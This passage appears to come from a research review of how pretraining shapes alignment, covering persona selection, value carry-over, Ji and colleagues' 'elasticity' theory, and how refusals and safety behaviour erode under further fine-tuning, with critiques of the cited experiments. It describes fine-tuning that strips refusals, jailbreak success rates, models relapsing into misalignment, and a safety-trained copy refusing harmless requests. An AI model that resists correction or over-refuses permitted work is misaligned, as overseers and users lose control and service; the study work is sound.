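Refusal is harder to explain this way. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack, including features for refusal, although one study put the share of such features below 1%. They are unsure whether these extend an existing character or are learned from scratch. The Pythia result at 50 billion tokens is also relevant because EleutherAI had collected Pythia's original training text by 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Any text from modern chatbots must have come from the extra web text, about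 1% of the model's pretraining. SFT is therefore unlikely to have worked mainly by selecting a modern chatbot character, although it could have drawn on polite, cautious people in the older text.

A result from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also hard to explain with a pure selection account. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had the model continue the user's text. The model wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, whereas the base model usually wrote both about equally often. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote text that wasn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but the model itself might also have acquired preferences.

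The persona selection model is hard to refute with early checkpoints. Marks and colleagues attribute many unhuman mistakes to a model's limited ability to portray the Assistant, and an early checkpoint has so little of this ability that almost any failure could be explained the same way. A fair test would first check whether the checkpoint can play a helpful expert when given a description of one, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues had checkpoints play Alex. If it can, but narrow fine-tuning still brings out none of the expert's other habits, that would be evidence against the persona selection model.

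### Values that carry over to new situations

The most direct evidence on carry-over comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). They wrote a set of values for an assistant and had another model add short first-person comments based on those values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in a final stage, and some never. All of them then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations.

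The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither stage of training had targeted. Among 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, those given the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 points less often than those given them only at the end. The difference was about 4 points among 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Model size and the amount of text both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

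For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), however, training on the comments only at the end worked at least as well as training on them throughout, so a developer who measured only refusal would have missed the advantage of starting early.

In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the written values. The models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited that article, at 21% of their usual rate on average, while the models that had never seen the comments didn't cite it at all. The assistant was therefore using something it had learned only in pretraining, though citing a value is much easier than acting on it.

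Minder and colleagues take their results as support for the persona selection model, and conclude that post-training can't install values that pretraining didn't teach. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments used only SFT on small models and judged the dilemmas by the probability of each option instead of by what the models wrote. The persona selection model also doesn't explain why timing mattered so much. The models trained on the comments only at the end of pretraining had learned from the same comments before SFT began, so the character should have been available to them too.

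The team released its pretraining checkpoints, so researchers could test carry-over more directly by giving the same SFT to checkpoints from the run with comments throughout and the run without them, then scoring each one on familiar requests and on the unfamiliar dilemmas. If carry-over improved at later checkpoints only in the run with comments, the comments would be responsible. If it improved in both runs, ordinary pretraining would be making the assistant's training generalise better.

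## Whether alignment training lasts as well on later checkpoints

Assistant behaviour also has to survive whatever training comes next. Developers often follow safety training with more training for other purposes, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. To test how well a behaviour lasts, researchers train it into a model, put the model through a second round of training and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If $R$ is the first round and $Q$ the second, the drop in the score for checkpoint $\theta_t$ is

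$$E(t) = S(R(\theta_t)) - S(Q(R(\theta_t))).$$

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on successive checkpoints in *Language Models Resist Alignment* and concluded that later ones lose a newly trained behaviour faster. Some newer evidence on refusals suggests the opposite.

### Training a behaviour in and then out

Ji and colleagues used checkpoints of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama from 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens into pretraining. For each of two tasks, they trained each checkpoint on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones.

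| | Film reviews | Safe conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | IMDb | BeaverTails |
| First round | Positive reviews | Safe answers |
| Second round | Negative reviews | Unsafe answers |
| Test | Continue a review from its first 2 to 8 tokens | Answer held-out prompts |
| Score | Share of continuations that a RoBERTa sentiment classifier labels positive | Average safety rating from a "cost model" |

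On both tasks, the later checkpoints' scores fell faster over the first negative examples and more slowly after that. Ji and colleagues call the fast fall "rebound". They show the results in graphs but don't give numbers for the size of the difference. They found the same trend on film reviews with checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens, and when they used DPO for the second round. Larger Qwen models also lost the behaviour faster than smaller ones.

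The fast start and the slow finish are probably a single finding. Suppose that two models' scores both fall from 90 towards 30, and that every 100 negative examples remove 18% of the remaining distance to 30 for the first model and 33% for the second. The second model loses 20 points over the first 100 examples, compared with 11 for the first model. Between the 1,000th and 2,000th examples, it loses only 1 point, compared with 7, because its score is already close to 30.

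A later checkpoint might also fall faster because the positive examples worked better on it, which gave it further to fall. Dividing the drop by the gain from the first round would correct for this. Each curve combines all four amounts of positive data, and the shading seems to show how results vary across those amounts rather than between repeated runs.

Negative examples also teach the opposite behaviour, so a model that learns quickly from any data would lose the first behaviour quickly too. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order with the Qwen models, training on negative examples before positive ones, the larger models again changed faster. This result is equally consistent with quick learning and rebound.

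However, models can lose a behaviour without learning its opposite. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a Llama 3.1 model that complied with none of a set of harmful requests after DPO safety training. It complied with 67.0% of the requests after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and with 67.9% after 5,000. A second round of fine-tuning on ordinary examples would be a better test of TinyLlama's checkpoints, because it doesn't reward unsafe answers.

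The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Under TinyLlama's cosine schedule, it was about 100%, 94% and 78% of its peak at the three earlier checkpoints, and about 33%, 16% and 10% at the three later ones. The schedule is therefore less likely to explain the trend among the earlier checkpoints. But those checkpoints differ tenfold in training tokens, and all six come from one small model's run.

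### The elasticity argument

Ji and colleagues attribute rebound to "elasticity", a tendency of models to return to what they learned in pretraining. Their argument treats training as compression. A model that gives a piece of text a high probability can encode it in few bits, so a lower loss means better compression. They then assume that a trained model compresses all its training data as one pool, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

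$$p_{\text{model}} = \frac{n_1p_1 + n_2p_2 + n_3p_3}{n_1+n_2+n_3}.$$

Here $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the sizes of the pretraining data, the alignment data and the data in the second round, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities of a given text in each. Ji and colleagues conclude that the second round changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less.

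Suppose pretraining contains a million polite replies and a million rude ones. Alignment training then adds 10,000 polite replies, and someone later adds 1,000 rude ones.

| Stage | Polite replies | Rude replies | Chance of a polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50.00% |
| After alignment | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 | 50.25% |
| After the second round | 1,010,000 | 1,001,000 | 50.22% |

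The second round moves the model back towards pretraining, raising the loss on the alignment data by 0.0005 and lowering the loss on the pretraining data by 0.0000024. The first change is about 210 times the second, which roughly fits the 200-to-1 ratio between the sizes of the two datasets.

The example also shows the argument's main weakness, which is that the pooling formula ignores the order of training. Real models change a great deal after a few thousand examples, because the examples seen last have far more influence than their share of the data. Both alignment and its removal depend on this effect. If models really pooled their data, 10,000 polite replies would hardly make the model in the example more polite, and alignment training would be almost useless.

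The formal version also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, so a few continuations are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation. It matters less than pooling, because the inverse proportion also appears in the example, which has only two kinds of reply.

Ji and colleagues define a normalised compression rate that rises when the model compresses a dataset better, but interpret a rise as worse compression. Taken literally, their published theorem therefore means that the second round improves the fit to both earlier datasets. The proof also drops a term as large as the result it keeps. With that term restored, the fit to the alignment data gets slightly better and the fit to the pretraining data gets slightly worse, the opposite of their intended conclusion.

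The paper's Peking University project page gives a different theorem. It assumes that pretraining already included text like the alignment data and text like the second-round data, as in the example above. The intended conclusion does follow from that assumption, but the theorem still relies on pooling.

TinyLlama is also an imperfect test of the theory. Its 3 trillion training tokens came from about three passes through the same data, so the model had seen the same amount of distinct text at all three later checkpoints. Even if repeats count as new data, the total was only 50% larger at the last of these checkpoints than at the first.

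Ji and colleagues' other main experiment used finished base models. During one pass of SFT, they saved three copies of a model, collected each copy's answers to held-out prompts and trained the copies on one another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. They take this as evidence that models resist alignment. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it may have been lower only because the earlier copies wrote less varied answers.

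### Elasticity and progressive sensitivity

Elasticity implies that later checkpoints retain their pretraining more firmly, while progressive sensitivity implies that fine-tuning destroys more of what they learned in it. The experiments behind these seemingly contradictory claims measured different things. Springer and colleagues tested progressive sensitivity by fine-tuning once and measuring how much general ability was left. Ji and colleagues tested elasticity by fine-tuning twice and measuring how much of the first round's effect was left.

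Both sets of results can therefore be true, and greater sensitivity might explain both without assuming that the model has any special tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. If the same weight change alters a later checkpoint's answers more, the first round of training will do more damage to its general ability, and the second round will remove the new behaviour faster.

The two explanations do conflict over the loss on pretraining text. If models pooled their pretraining and fine-tuning data, a fixed amount of fine-tuning would raise that loss less after longer pretraining, because the fine-tuning data would be a smaller share of the total. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the loss rose more after longer pretraining.

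Li and colleagues found something similar in chat behaviour. They fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on Anthropic-HH and on Alpaca, another set of instruction examples, and compared the two resulting models head to head. The choice of dataset made more difference after longer pretraining. New data thus shaped later checkpoints more easily, which is hard to reconcile with growing resistance to it.

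A direct test of elasticity would check whether the second round moves a model's answers closer to those of its original checkpoint. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of distance for finished models. They fine-tuned aligned Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples, selecting those with either the largest gradients or moderate ones. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded afterwards and the fine-tuned models' Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pretrained and aligned models.

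| Model and examples | Attacks that succeeded | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, moderate gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, moderate gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The less safe models also ended up closer to the pretrained ones, as elasticity would predict. However, these figures only compare fine-tuned models with each other, so they don't show that either kind moved from the aligned model back toward the pretrained one. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, so part of the shift may be a change in answer length. Repeating the measurement on a series of pretraining checkpoints would show whether models revert more strongly after longer pretraining.

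### Narrow training data and leftover traces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated the two-round test on newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using three random seeds. Safety again disappeared quickly when they trained on unsafe answers. This happened however long the first round had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues define rebound as a faster return after deeper alignment. A little harmless data removed misaligned behaviour just as easily.

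Their theory doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. It depends on how varied the model's answers are. In the simplest case, the pull back from the current behaviour is

$$F = -s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2,$$

where $s$ is the probability of a safe answer, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of the next token $i$ among safe and unsafe answers. Suppose that $s$ is 0.9 and that unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings. If every safe answer begins with the same token, $F$ is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If safe answers also have ten equally likely openings, it is only −0.08.

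To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, from a single fixed template to a wide range of styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second round of training used ordinary instructions. A later checkpoint might copy the first round's examples more closely and so give narrower answers. This could produce the TinyLlama trend without elasticity, but Huang and colleagues didn't compare pretraining checkpoints.

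They also found that the second round doesn't fully restore the original model. They took models whose safety scores had fallen back to the starting level and gave them the first round's data again. Models that had originally trained on that data for longer relearned the behaviour faster, a difference that measuring behaviour alone would miss. The same happened with misaligned behaviour, so a model that no longer seems misaligned may need only a few steps of training on misaligned data to become misaligned again.

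### The pretraining imprint

Lu and colleagues found another difference that ordinary tests miss. They made six copies of the OLMo-2-1B checkpoint at 49 billion tokens and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source: web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then applied the same SFT and DPO to all six.

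After SFT, the safety copy's refusal rate was 1.3 points below the web copy's, and the two did about equally well on instruction following and general ability. The six copies weren't perfectly matched, as Lu and colleagues' test across all of them gives $F = 3.3$, just significant at the 5% level. DPO then affected the safety and web copies differently. The table gives the drop in refusals in percentage points, including a version without the extra text.

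| Test of harmful requests | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Lu and colleagues call this hidden difference a "pretraining imprint". It also appeared when two copies were trained with RL to find greatest common divisors. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. A Pythia model gave a similar result with DPO, where refusals fell by 25.3 and 10.5 points respectively.

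In one check of the OLMo copies, DPO changed the weights of the web and safety copies by almost the same amount. So weight changes of the same size can damage a behaviour to different degrees, even in two models with the same amount of pretraining.

The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the safety text and the differently filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 when it came first. Pooling can't explain the difference, because both copies saw the same data.

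Synthetic educational text also helped, and the copy trained on it ended with a refusal rate that wasn't significantly different from the safety copy's. The lasting effect was a broad tendency to refuse. The safety copy refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety copy also scored 0.9 points lower on general ability.

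The advantage of safety text over web text shrank when Lu and colleagues added the 500 million tokens later in pretraining. It was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it could easily be zero. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the text's shrinking share of the training data. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens of safety text had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none. But using less text also means fewer training steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text's share.

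### Refusals that lasted better on a later checkpoint

The safety text may also have had a smaller drop in refusals to prevent at 4 trillion tokens. The web copy of that checkpoint still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so its refusal rate could have fallen by at most 15 points, less than half the drop at 49 billion tokens.

This is the opposite of the TinyLlama trend. The second round of training may explain the difference, since Ji and colleagues trained directly against the first behaviour, while Lu and colleagues used general preference data. The early OLMo checkpoint's refusals may also have depended on a few surface features of the requests. Two checkpoints can't establish a steady trend, but they are enough to reject a general rule that later checkpoints lose their alignment faster.

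The content of the pretraining text may matter more than its length. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models that learned to reflect on safety only in post-training with models that also learned it in pretraining. Both kept the behaviour through harmless fine-tuning. Under adversarial fine-tuning, the models that learned it only in post-training lost it quickly, while the others kept it longer. The others had also trained on far more safety reflections, so the benefit may come from the amount of this training as much as from its timing.

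Developers may not need to include examples of well-behaved AI from the start of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models that saw such examples throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the last 1% of base-model training.
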